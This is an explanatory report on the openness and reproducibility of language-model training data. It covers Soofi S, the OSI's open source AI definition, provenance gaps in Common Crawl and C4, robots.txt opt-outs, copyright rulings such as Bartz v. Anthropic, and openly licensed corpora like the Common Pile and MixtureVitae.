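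To train Soofi S, Droste and colleagues copied the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without changes and took most of their training data from Nvidia's public datasets. They raised the German share to 7.2% in the first phase of training and 15.3% in the second, whereas all languages other than English made up 5% of Nvidia's mixture. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher than Nemotron in German and 0.6 points higher in English. Droste and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, which is plausible because the architecture is identical, although one run of each model isn't enough to rule out other causes.

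### What "open source" requires

People disagree about whether a model is open source if some of its training data is secret. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must provide three things:

- the model's parameters
- the complete code for processing the data and training the model, with the settings used
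- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system"

The last requirement is closest to functional reproduction, since the Open Source Initiative does not ask for the same corpus or the same model weights. The definition does not mention sampling weights, but they should count as settings in the training code.

Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes:

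| Class of data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and share it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, medical records | Describe it in detail |

The OSI's definition of open source AI allows unshareable data because the law often permits training on text that a developer may not pass on. Privacy rules protect medical records, and a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. The OSI argues that requiring every developer to share all training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. A hospital with a good description of the data could still build a similar dataset from its own patients' records.

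The OSI also rejects the idea that training data is a model's source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, but developers usually change a model by training it further, which depends more on the parameters and the code than on the original training data.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition for software, disagrees. According to The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), he regards the training data as the source code and thinks the old definition would have worked for AI. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the Free Software Foundation similarly does not consider a machine learning application free unless its training data is free too. Kooyman, who presented the foundation's criteria, said users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Why open source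 genrerative AI must include full access to training data* takes the same side, and Droste and colleagues cite the group behind the index for a standard that requires every training token to be redistributable.

Some people who publish their own data also support the OSI's definition. In Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, which made Pythia, called it a necessary step. When volunteers tested the definition on models, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The definition is therefore strict enough to exclude most open-weight models.

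Someone who wants to adapt a model can manage with the parameters, the code and a good description of the data. Many users want even less. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that members of *r/LocalLLaMA*, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, know that many "open" releases are incomplete but consider retraining infeasible and see little practical value in the full pipeline. But someone who wants to know what a model learned from needs the actual text, because a description contains only what the developer noticed.

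Droste and colleagues had an example of this in their own work. Part of the training data for Soofi S was a small dataset of rewritten questions from the training sections of 25 standard tests. Soon after they published it, outsiders found that it also contained questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA has only one section, and its files are labeled "train", so the program that built the dataset included it by mistake. Three other tests had the same problem.

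The developers had not found it odd that the model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 in the last part of training, because other scores had risen by similar amounts. Their description of the dataset was wrong, and nobody could have found the error by reading the description. They removed GPQA from their results and released a corrected dataset.

### How much of Soofi S another team could rebuild

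Droste and colleagues say that Soofi S meets the OSI's definition and falls short of the stricter standard in only one source, Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade journals. They licensed the archive but are not allowed to redistribute it. It makes up 1.3% of the first phase of training, and they estimate that another team could rebuild about 99% of the whole mixture.

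Genios probably counts as obtainable data under the OSI's definition, since a company sells access to it. The developers say where to get the archive, as the definition requires. It is less certain whether the company would license the same articles to another team.

The 99% figure makes Genios look less important than it is. Genios supplied roughly 300 billion of the 1.65 trillion German tokens prepared for the first phase, or 18%. A team without it could rebuild nearly all of the English data but would lack that share of the German data, and the model is designed for German. The rest of the German text includes a lot of machine translation and synthetic text, so professional journalism may be hard to replace.

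The other 99% is also less certain than it sounds:

- The second phase used a pre-release version of a German web collection, HPLT 4, and the final version may differ.
- The corrected test-question dataset is not the one the model trained on, although it made up only about 0.05% of the second phase.
- The token counts for the first two phases come from the public pages of each dataset, whose creators used different tokenizers, so they are approximate.
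- The developers prepared 23 trillion tokens for the first phase, counting repeats of the same text, and used 20 trillion. A rebuilt corpus alone does not determine which documents or repeats training left out.

A functional reproduction is still possible, but an exact one is not unless the developers also supply the original files and their order.

Droste and colleagues count a source as meeting the stricter standard if the public can obtain it, but being able to download a dataset does not give someone the right to redistribute every page in it. Most of their data is web text, which its authors generally did not license for redistribution. If the standard requires that right, the share that fails could be far larger than 1%.

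Whether Soofi S meets the OSI's test depends on how much a "substantially equivalent" model may differ from the original. A team could measure the difference Genios makes to the German scores by training a model without it, but the original run took about 253,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s.

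## Tracing where training text came from

The developers of Soofi S can name almost every dataset in their mixture, but they can't say who wrote most of the text. A text's provenance is the record of its whole path from author to model. A dataset's name identifies only one point on that path, and a reader can lose track of the text at every step.

| Step | What a reader needs | How the trail breaks |
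|---|---|---|
| Author to website | The original author or publisher | Other sites republish the text |
| Website to crawl | The page's address and the snapshot | The dataset keeps the text without its address |
| Crawl to filtered dataset | The filter code and the pages it kept | Nobody lists what the filter removed |
| Filtered dataset to combined dataset | Dataset versions and a source label on each document | One page arrives through several datasets |
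| Combined dataset to training run | Weights, seed and order | Training uses only part of the data |

### What a dataset's name leaves out

People can know that a model was trained on C4 without knowing what C4 contains. C4, one of LLaMA's sources, is a filtered copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its creators released scripts for rebuilding it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a copy that anyone could download and examined its 365 million documents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

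The largest website in C4 was Google's patent search, which offers English machine translations of foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require another language, so many of them are probably machine translations. Some applicants supply their own English version, so this share is an upper limit on machine translations from those offices. In a sample of 175,000 pages, servers in the United States hosted 51.3%. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, though many Indian sites may use servers abroad.

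Dodge and colleagues also examined pages that C4's creators had deleted for containing any word from a list of "bad" words. They sorted 100,000 of these pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The word list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 6.2% of those it labelled as white-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets and census data, so its labels are rough, but the gap is very large.

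Their totals also show that the word list acted partly as a filter on length. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Readers would not learn this from the phrase "filtered for offensive language".

### Datasets inside datasets

Training text is harder to trace when developers combine datasets that overlap. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a language model for finance, lists Wikipedia as 3.35% of the training data, but that figure covers only a dump from July 2022. The training data also included C4 and the Pile, which both contain older copies of Wikipedia, so the true share was higher and the model may have been trained on three versions of the same article.

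OPEN-1B is a good test of how far a reader can trace nested data. An auditor can rebuild the exact order of its training documents, but tracing a document back to its origin is harder. Proof-Pile-2, which supplied 8% of the tokens, is itself a combination of arXiv papers, mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath) and mathematical code (Algebraic Stack). Donaghy and colleagues give the ratio as 29:15:11 without a unit. If it counts tokens, OPEN-1B's 400 billion training tokens included these amounts:

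| Part of Proof-Pile-2 | Share of Proof-Pile-2 | Share of OPEN-1B's training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 52.7% | 4.2% | 16.9 billion |
| OpenWebMath | 27.3% | 2.2% | 8.7 billion |
| Algebraic Stack | 20.0% | 1.6% | 6.4 billion |

The ratio is unlikely to be based on document counts. Proof-Pile-2 has 5.3 million documents, so the ratio would mean that arXiv supplied 2.8 million papers, more than it held when the dataset came out. The three numbers add up to 55, so they may be sizes in billions of tokens. But Donaghy and colleagues counted only 36.0 billion tokens in their copy. A different tokenizer could explain part of the gap. If they used only some of the files, the ratio may not apply to their copy.

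A reader could settle this by counting the tokens in the published files, as long as the files still show which part each document came from. The original teams' filters mostly determine which web pages are in the dataset. Donaghy and colleagues added only three rules: a minimum educational score for FineWeb-Edu, a licence and size limit for code, and the removal of empty documents.

They also write that the model saw no document twice, but this is true only within each dataset. OpenWebMath and the two web datasets all draw on Common Crawl, so the same page can appear in all three and count as three documents.

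### What Common Crawl leaves out

Many datasets start from Common Crawl and so share its gaps. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured these gaps for Slovakia, which publishes the full list of its registered domains. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random and checked which ones appeared in Common Crawl's snapshots from July to September 2026. Of the 7,787 sites that responded, 5,777 (74%) were missing from the snapshots.

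Only 2.75% of the missing sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, so most were probably missing because the crawler had not reached them. Many are likely to be small, and combining years of snapshots would find more of them. The sites that block the crawler are a more lasting gap. They made up only 0.35% of the sites that Common Crawl had recorded, so a dataset built from its archive contains little evidence of which sites refused.

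### Websites that block AI crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit and which pages they may fetch. Crawlers can ignore it, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used monthly copies from the Internet Archive to trace how these files changed from January 2016 to April 2024 on 14,000 web domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of the domains were the largest sources of tokens in the three corpora, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three.

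They counted a token as restricted if its website completely blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives.

| Tokens from | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All websites in the three corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest websites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

The increase began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google introduced names that websites could use to block their AI crawlers. Among C4's largest websites, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. The second figure is the better guide to what a new Common Crawl dataset would lose, since Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows only the rules that apply to it.

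Longpre and colleagues expected another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens to become restricted by April 2025. The next measurement was roughly in line with this. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) checked FineWeb-Edu against robots.txt files from January 2025 and found that excluding the restricted sites removed 8% of the tokens. The comparison is loose because they used a different corpus and their own list of crawlers.

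Lawenda's figures from October 2026 look much lower, but they don't show that restrictions have eased. Of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, only 1.3% opted out of AI training. This average counts every site equally, and popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% had opted out. No later study has repeated the token counts for the same corpora.

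Lawenda also found that a page's author often had no part in the decision to opt out. A single template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Shoptet seems to have added the opt-out line to its customers' files in August or September 2026, with "no AI training" as the default. Two teams that excluded opt-outs from the same Czech pages, one in July and the other in October, would have kept different shops.

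### Rebuilding a corpus from links

Some datasets contain the text or images, while others list web addresses from which users must download them. If a dataset also names the Common Crawl snapshot for each address, users can retrieve the archived copy. Otherwise, they get whatever the site serves today, which may be a new version of the page, an error message or nothing.

Other archives can't always fill the gap. Dodge and colleagues found that the Internet Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses they looked up from C4. Owners also withdraw material. StarCoderData, a widely used code collection, excludes files whose owners opted out, so a later version may lack files that an earlier model trained on.

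Sites may also refuse the new download. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) studied CommonPool, a set of images and captions taken from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. CCBot respects such files, and the paper attributes their presence to owners adding the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Anyone downloading the images now uses a different crawler name, so the rule against CCBot may not stop them even though the owner has withdrawn consent. Other sites block crawlers through their network provider, which leaves no trace in robots.txt.

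A team's network may also affect which files it can download. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second release of the Swiss Apertus models, which accept images and sound as well as text. The team downloaded images from their original addresses through a national supercomputing center, which used blocklists to protect its network. Another team with different blocklists could receive different images from the same list of links.

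The pages that can still be collected are not a random sample of the original corpus. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A corpus gathered again today in compliance with these files would therefore contain less news from reputable sites than the original, even if it were the same size.

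### Applying today's opt-outs to old crawls

Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file that a site had on the day of the crawl, so a page crawled in 2015 stays in the archive even if its owner blocked AI crawlers in 2024. For the first Apertus models, the developers honored the later decision, as *Apertus* (2025) explains. They took the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text and fetched each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, or all crawlers, they removed the site's pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. They kept the pages of any site whose file they could not retrieve.

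This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The English figure does not independently confirm Fan and colleagues' result, since the two projects shared some researchers and used the same filter.

The filter makes the corpus harder to reproduce, because the result depends on more than the archived pages:

- **The date.** A team that fetches the files today will remove different sites. To get the same corpus, it needs the January 2025 files or the list of excluded domains.
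- **The list of crawlers.** In the published counts for English, 82% of the removed documents came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler and 64% from sites that blocked CCBot. A filter that looked only for CCBot would have kept about a third of them.
- **The treatment of unknown sites.** Xu and colleagues tested two rules on MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Removing only sites known to have opted out cost about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would have cost about 96%.

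The counts are also hard to use as a check. One table in *Apertus* shows FineWeb-Edu shrinking from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens. Another puts the removed English text at 6.7 billion characters, which is under 2 billion tokens, or less than half a percent of that reduction. The second table may describe a sample. A team trying to match it could not tell from a mismatch whether its own filter was wrong.

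Repeating the original training run exactly requires using pages whose owners may have opted out since January 2025, so a team that respects those newer opt-outs has to train on different data. Better documentation can't remove this conflict, which will grow as more sites opt out.

Functional reproduction is affected much less. Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the restricted pages. The average score across ten general tests was 42.5 with these pages, 42.8 without them, and 42.6 when they also removed 1,158 news publishers. The filter did reduce performance in medicine, where a few large publishers matter more. These results may not hold for much larger models.

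One reason for the small effect is that filtering by website does not remove every copy of a text. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or word pieces with pages from the *New York Times* website. These made up 0.354% of the original corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, a drop of only a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished, so the address where a crawler found a text may not show where it originally came from.

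### Text written by another model

When a language model writes a training document, there is no human author at the start of the chain. It has two origins instead. One is the seed text, such as a web page that the model translated or rewrote, which has a provenance of its own. The other is the model, which learned from training data that its developer may never have described. To make such a document traceable, a developer has to record:

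- the model's exact version and its sampling settings
- the complete prompt
- the seed text, with its address and snapshot
- any filter that discarded some of the model's answers

Even with all four, another team would probably not get the same words, because models usually pick each token partly at random and rounding differs between machines. Reproducing the text therefore requires a saved copy, though the record still explains how it was made.

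C4's translated patents were an early form of synthetic text, and newer mixtures contain much more of it. Xu and colleagues list FineTranslations, a large set of machine-translated web pages, at 2.8% of the text-only tokens in the first two stages of training and 5.9% in the third. For their 8-billion-parameter model, this is about 75 billion tokens, and SYNTH, a dataset of model-written text, adds about 15 billion. Their mixture table gives each dataset's name and share, and a public list gives the versions and licences. Neither includes the prompts used to generate the text, so readers have to look for them in each dataset's own documentation.

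The seed text matters most when somebody wants a document removed. If a site opts out, a filter can delete its pages by address, but it can find translations of them only if the dataset kept the original addresses. Deduplication will not catch a translation or a thorough rewrite, since either shares few runs of words with its source. For this reason, Xu and colleagues prefer datasets that keep addresses. They note that they cannot apply opt-outs by website when an image dataset records only a hosting service or the name of another dataset.

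A record of seed texts could also have exposed the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data before release. If each rewritten question had been labeled with the test it came from, counting the questions by test would have revealed GPQA.

Models also influence which human-written text enters a corpus. To choose code for the first Apertus models, the developers had a Qwen model grade a sample of files for quality and educational value, then trained smaller classifiers to grade the rest. To understand why the corpus includes one program and not another, a reader needs to know the Qwen model's version and the instructions it received.

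## Licences, copyright and what may be passed on

Knowing where a text came from is not enough to determine what a developer may do with it. A developer can have the right to train on a text but not to publish it. In that case, nobody else can repeat the training run exactly, however well the developer describes the data. This problem is easy to miss because "licence" can refer to a whole dataset or to a single page inside it.

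### Three permissions

| Permission | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Licence on a compiled dataset | The collection as a collection | The people who compiled it |
| Rights in each work | Copying, adapting and sharing one page, book or program | The author or publisher |
| Legal ground for training | Copying a work in order to train a model | A licence from the rights holder, or an exception in the law |

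Many large web corpora, including Dolma and FineWeb, carry an open licence, ODC-By. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this licence does not cover the individual documents. Someone who downloads FineWeb therefore has permission from its compilers but not from the people who wrote the pages.

In the United States, most developers who train on unlicensed text rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The European Union has two exceptions for text and data mining, adopted in 2019. One covers research organisations, and the other covers anyone unless the rights holder has opted out. Both let developers make copies for analysis but not publish them. Research organisations may keep their copies to verify results, which helps the original team more than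 outsiders who want to repeat the work.

These rules give different answers for training and for publishing:

| Text | May a developer train on it? | May the developer publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain book | Yes | Yes |
| Article under a Creative Commons attribution licence (CC BY) | Yes | Yes, with credit to the author |
| Ordinary web page | Often, under fair use or a mining exception | Usually only with the owner's permission |
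| Newspaper archive under contract | If the contract allows it | Only if the contract allows it |
| Printed book that the developer bought and scanned | Yes, according to one US ruling | Only with the owner's permission |

The newspaper row describes Genios, the archive that the developers of Soofi S licensed but could not redistribute. The last row describes Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the company spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

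The judge found this lawful, but another team could repeat it only by buying and scanning the same books. That team would also need to know which books went into which model, because Anthropic used different subsets for different training runs. During the case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of several mixtures, then took it back in April 2025.

Dataset publishers can avoid republishing works by publishing links to them instead. LAION, a German nonprofit, did this with images. In September 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's claim over the copy LAION had made while building its dataset. Links stop working over time, however, as the last section described.

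### Books3

Books3 is a collection of 196,640 books in plain text. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, released it in 2020 using files from a private site where members shared pirated ebooks. That year EleutherAI included it in the Pile, where it made up about 12% of the bytes. Touvron and colleagues then took LLaMA's books from Books3 and from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books. Books made up 4.5% of the larger LLaMA models' training tokens, or about 63 billion.

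Weber and colleagues included Books3 when they rebuilt LLaMA's data as RedPajama-V1, but later removed it because of copyright problems. Rights holders also sent takedown notices over the Pile. Even with LLaMA's description of its books, a team today has no lawful place to download most of them.

Project Gutenberg is too small to replace LLaMA's book data. The version that Kandpal and colleagues cleaned for Comma takes up 20.1 gigabytes, while LLaMA's books took up 85. At LLaMA's rate of 3.0 bytes per token, it would come to about 6.7 billion tokens. To keep books at 4.5% of LLaMA's training tokens, a team would have to repeat this text more than nine times, whereas LLaMA's training repeated its books 2.23 times.

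Other public-domain books could make up the shortfall in quantity. Comma's sources include 46.3 gigabytes of books from before 1929 and 35.6 gigabytes from the Library of Congress. With Gutenberg, the total is 102 gigabytes, more book data than LLaMA had. Many of these books, however, are scans with recognition errors. Kandpal and colleagues repeated most of their smaller sources six times, but they used none of these three collections more than once and only a quarter of the Library of Congress books. Because the books are old, a replica with the right number of book tokens would still lack most of the modern fiction and non-fiction that LLaMA learned from.

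The removal also made the models trained on RedPajama-V1 harder to reproduce. Together AI and OpenLM Research had both released their 7-billion-parameter models by mid-2023, probably before Books3 disappeared from the dataset, so someone who downloads RedPajama-V1 now would probably not get the corpus behind either model. Nobody has published a version of LLaMA trained without Books3, so the effect of leaving it out on performance is unknown. Weber and colleagues do not mention its absence when they suggest causes for their own model's lower scores.

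### What the courts have decided

No US court has ruled on whether a developer may publish a training corpus made of unlicensed text. The decisions so far concern training and how developers obtained their copies.

**Bartz v. Anthropic.** On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on a case that three authors had brought over books in Anthropic's collection. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million books from a pirate library called LibGen and two million from another. Alsup reached a separate conclusion on each use:

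- Training language models on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use.
- Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also a fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy and Anthropic did not redistribute any.
- Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not a fair use, even though Anthropic trained on some of them.

The second conclusion depends on Anthropic having kept the scans to itself. Alsup also stressed that the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. A developer who published the same books as a dataset could not rely on either fact, so the ruling offers more protection to developers who keep their corpora secret.

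On July 20, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. At that rate, the books in Books3 would cost about $590 million, although some of them would probably not qualify for payment. The settlement does not bind other courts, but it gives anyone thinking of hosting such a collection an idea of the price.

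In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided on June 25, 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's training of its Llama models on books was also fair use. He was more sympathetic than Alsup to the authors' side, as Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) explains. He asked whether AI-written works could flood the market for the books used in training. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, he considered this harm highly relevant, but Meta won because the authors had no evidence of it. Other authors could win with better evidence.

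The one claim still open in the case is also the closest to the question of passing on a corpus. Meta obtained pirated books through BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others. The authors suing Meta argue that it therefore distributed their books. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, reports that Meta calls the uploading an inherent part of BitTorrent and defends it with the same fair use argument. The authors point to a script that a Meta engineer wrote to limit uploading, and on September 11, 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of its servers.

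Neither outcome would help open datasets much. If Meta loses for uploading books as a side effect, people who post books deliberately will be in a worse position than Meta. If Meta wins because the uploading was unavoidable, people who post books deliberately could not use the same defence.

The first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training came on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. A lower court had rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, and the Third Circuit agreed, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* notes that Ross was training a competing research product.

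Ross did not build a generative model, so the ruling may not apply to companies such as Anthropic and Meta, but it does matter for legal text in training corpora. The court held that Westlaw's headnotes can be copyrighted, although court decisions themselves are in the public domain, so a page that combines the two is only partly free to copy. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, since a headnote that closely follows a judge's own words is a plausible example.

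### Wrong and missing licences

To avoid these disputes, developers can use only text whose owners allow sharing, but they first have to find out what the owners allow. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, it found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. The wrong labels were often more permissive than those the creators had chosen. Most of the datasets were small collections for fine-tuning, so the figures do not measure how often large pretraining corpora are mislabelled. However, developers now mix many such collections into pretraining data, as the Gaperon and Soofi S teams did.

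Some errors come from what Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering, where someone who doesn't own a work reposts it under an open licence. Others come from confusion. Kandpal and colleagues describe programmers who write "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", and pages that reserve all rights but also declare a Creative Commons licence. Software also misses many real licences because website owners often show them as images.

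A few errors are enough to cause trouble in a combined corpus. If each source had a 5% chance of carrying a wrong licence, a corpus of 30 sources would have a 79% chance of containing at least one:

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

### How the Common Pile chose its sources

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile to find out whether text that anyone may share is enough to train a good model. They accepted public-domain works and texts whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. These licences include CC BY and common software licences such as MIT, but not Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or changes.

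They also included a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. This ruled out the paper index OpenAlex, the transcript collection YouTube Commons, and a set of Hacker News discussions. In place of YouTube Commons, they made their own transcripts from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels. They left out text written by language models because it is unclear whether anyone may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

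Web pages needed the most checking. A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, but it also picked up pages where only a photograph had an open licence. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept those where the licence covered all their content. Filtering left 58 gigabytes of web text, whereas LLaMA's 3.3 terabytes of Common Crawl text came from only five snapshots.

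The Common Pile contains 2.5 million arXiv abstracts, which are all free to share, but only 321,000 full papers, about one for every eight abstracts. The whole collection took up 7.6 terabytes, most of it code, before Kandpal and colleagues filtered and deduplicated it down to 1.8 terabytes.

Even with this care, some licences may be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include some unlicensed text, such as quotations from copyrighted books in government reports. Owners may also have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024.

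### How well Comma performed

The team first compared datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of each. The table shows the average score on seven tests and the score on one of them, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

| Training data | Type of text | Average of seven tests | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
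| FineWeb | Unlicensed web pages | 42.4 | 48.2 |
| OSCAR | Unlicensed web pages | 39.4 | 40.8 |
| Comma's mixture | Openly licensed | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| The Pile | Mostly unlicensed, 22 sources | 38.0 | 35.8 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly openly licensed | 35.3 | 33.8 |
| KL3M | Openly licensed, mainly government documents | 34.2 | 29.9 |

The averages in the original table are one to two points higher. They seem to include an eighth test, Winogrande, which Kandpal and colleagues say they left out because Comma's data contains questions from it. The datasets rank in the same order either way. Comma's mixture is clearly the best of the openly licensed ones, but FineWeb's unlicensed web text is better.

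They then trained the two Comma models, each with 7 billion parameters, and compared them with models of the same size and a similar amount of training. The table separates nine tests of knowledge and reasoning from two tests of programming.

| Model | Tokens | Nine general tests | Two programming tests | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 59.8 | 30.8 | 54.5 |
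| MPT | 1 trillion | 59.7 | 30.3 | 54.3 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 59.9 | 27.6 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 1 trillion | 56.4 | 13.5 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 62.2 | 43.5 | 58.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 62.1 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 58.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 |

Comma's lead at 1 trillion tokens comes entirely from programming. On the general tests it is about a point behind every model except RedPajama-INCITE. Code made up 13% of Comma's mixture and 4.5% of LLaMA's, so part of the lead is probably due to the sampling weights rather than the licences.

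Small choices can also produce a lead of this size. The released Comma model is an average of ten checkpoints from the end of training. Without averaging, the same run scored 53.6, level with LLaMA and behind three of the others. Two other runs with different settings scored 53.5 and 53.8. Comma therefore seems about as good as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, which is what the experiment was designed to test.

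Those rivals date from 2023 and early 2024, however. Kandpal and colleagues also list Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3. They don't treat this as a fair comparison, but it shows how much longer training runs had become. At four bytes per token, Comma's filtered text amounts to about 460 billion tokens, so a run of 36 trillion would have to repeat it 78 times. Sedova and colleagues found that repeating a scarce source began to do harm at only 15 to 20 passes. A developer who wants a much larger model needs more openly licensed text. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

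### Too few everyday topics

Openly licensed text covers some subjects much better than others. Governments, scientists and programmers often release their work for free use, but people who write about sports, hobbies and home life rarely do. Comma's weakest result, on HellaSwag, reflects this. Comma scored 62.6 and LLaMA scored 76.2, and doubling Comma's training raised its score only to 64.4. Kandpal and colleagues cite other work that found HellaSwag scores depend heavily on blogs, tutorials and hobby pages.

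Coverage is uneven even within science. The largest source in Comma's mixture, at 27% of the tokens, is a set of 6.3 million research papers. About 2.4 million concern medicine, while fewer than 28,000 concern philosophy. Higher sampling weights can't fix this, because repeating the few available texts adds no new topics.

### MixtureVitae

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, tried to fill these gaps by accepting somewhat more legal risk. Their corpus has 211.1 billion tokens, and they sort its sources into three tiers:

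1. Works in the public domain or under clear open licences, along with text that openly licensed models wrote from openly licensed material.
2. Code from public repositories, where software detected an open licence for the repository but individual files may differ.
3. Government works, including websites with no explicit licence.

One group searched existing web corpora for pages with licence phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and dropped pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". It also accepted pages from a list of government and international websites.

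The MixtureVitae paper compares several datasets by training models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of each. Models trained on MixtureVitae had a much higher average score across ten tests than those trained on Comma's data or Common Corpus. By the end of training, they had roughly caught up with models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two collections of unlicensed web text, but those trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC remained ahead. The MixtureVitae models were especially strong in mathematics and programming.

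The mixture includes many instructions and worked solutions, which the web corpora mostly lack, so its advantage may come more from the type of text than from careful licensing. On HellaSwag and three other tests, it did no better than Comma's data, and both trailed the unlicensed datasets. Adding synthetic text did not make up for the missing everyday topics.

The gain in performance came partly from sources that Kandpal and colleagues had rejected. MixtureVitae includes YouTube Commons, and language models generated much of MixtureVitae's text. Those models have open licences, but their developers may have trained them on unlicensed text. The search for licence phrases can also admit a page where only a picture is free to use, a mistake that Kandpal and colleagues corrected by hand.

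For the third tier of MixtureVitae, Nguyen and colleagues justify including government works as fair use, citing the works' public purpose and the small effect on any market. They also accept some text under the EU's text and data mining exception. That exception gives developers grounds to copy text for training, but it does not cover publishing the text for others to download, as MixtureVitae does. A fair use argument might cover this, since few government agencies sell their web pages, but no court has tested that argument for a published training corpus.

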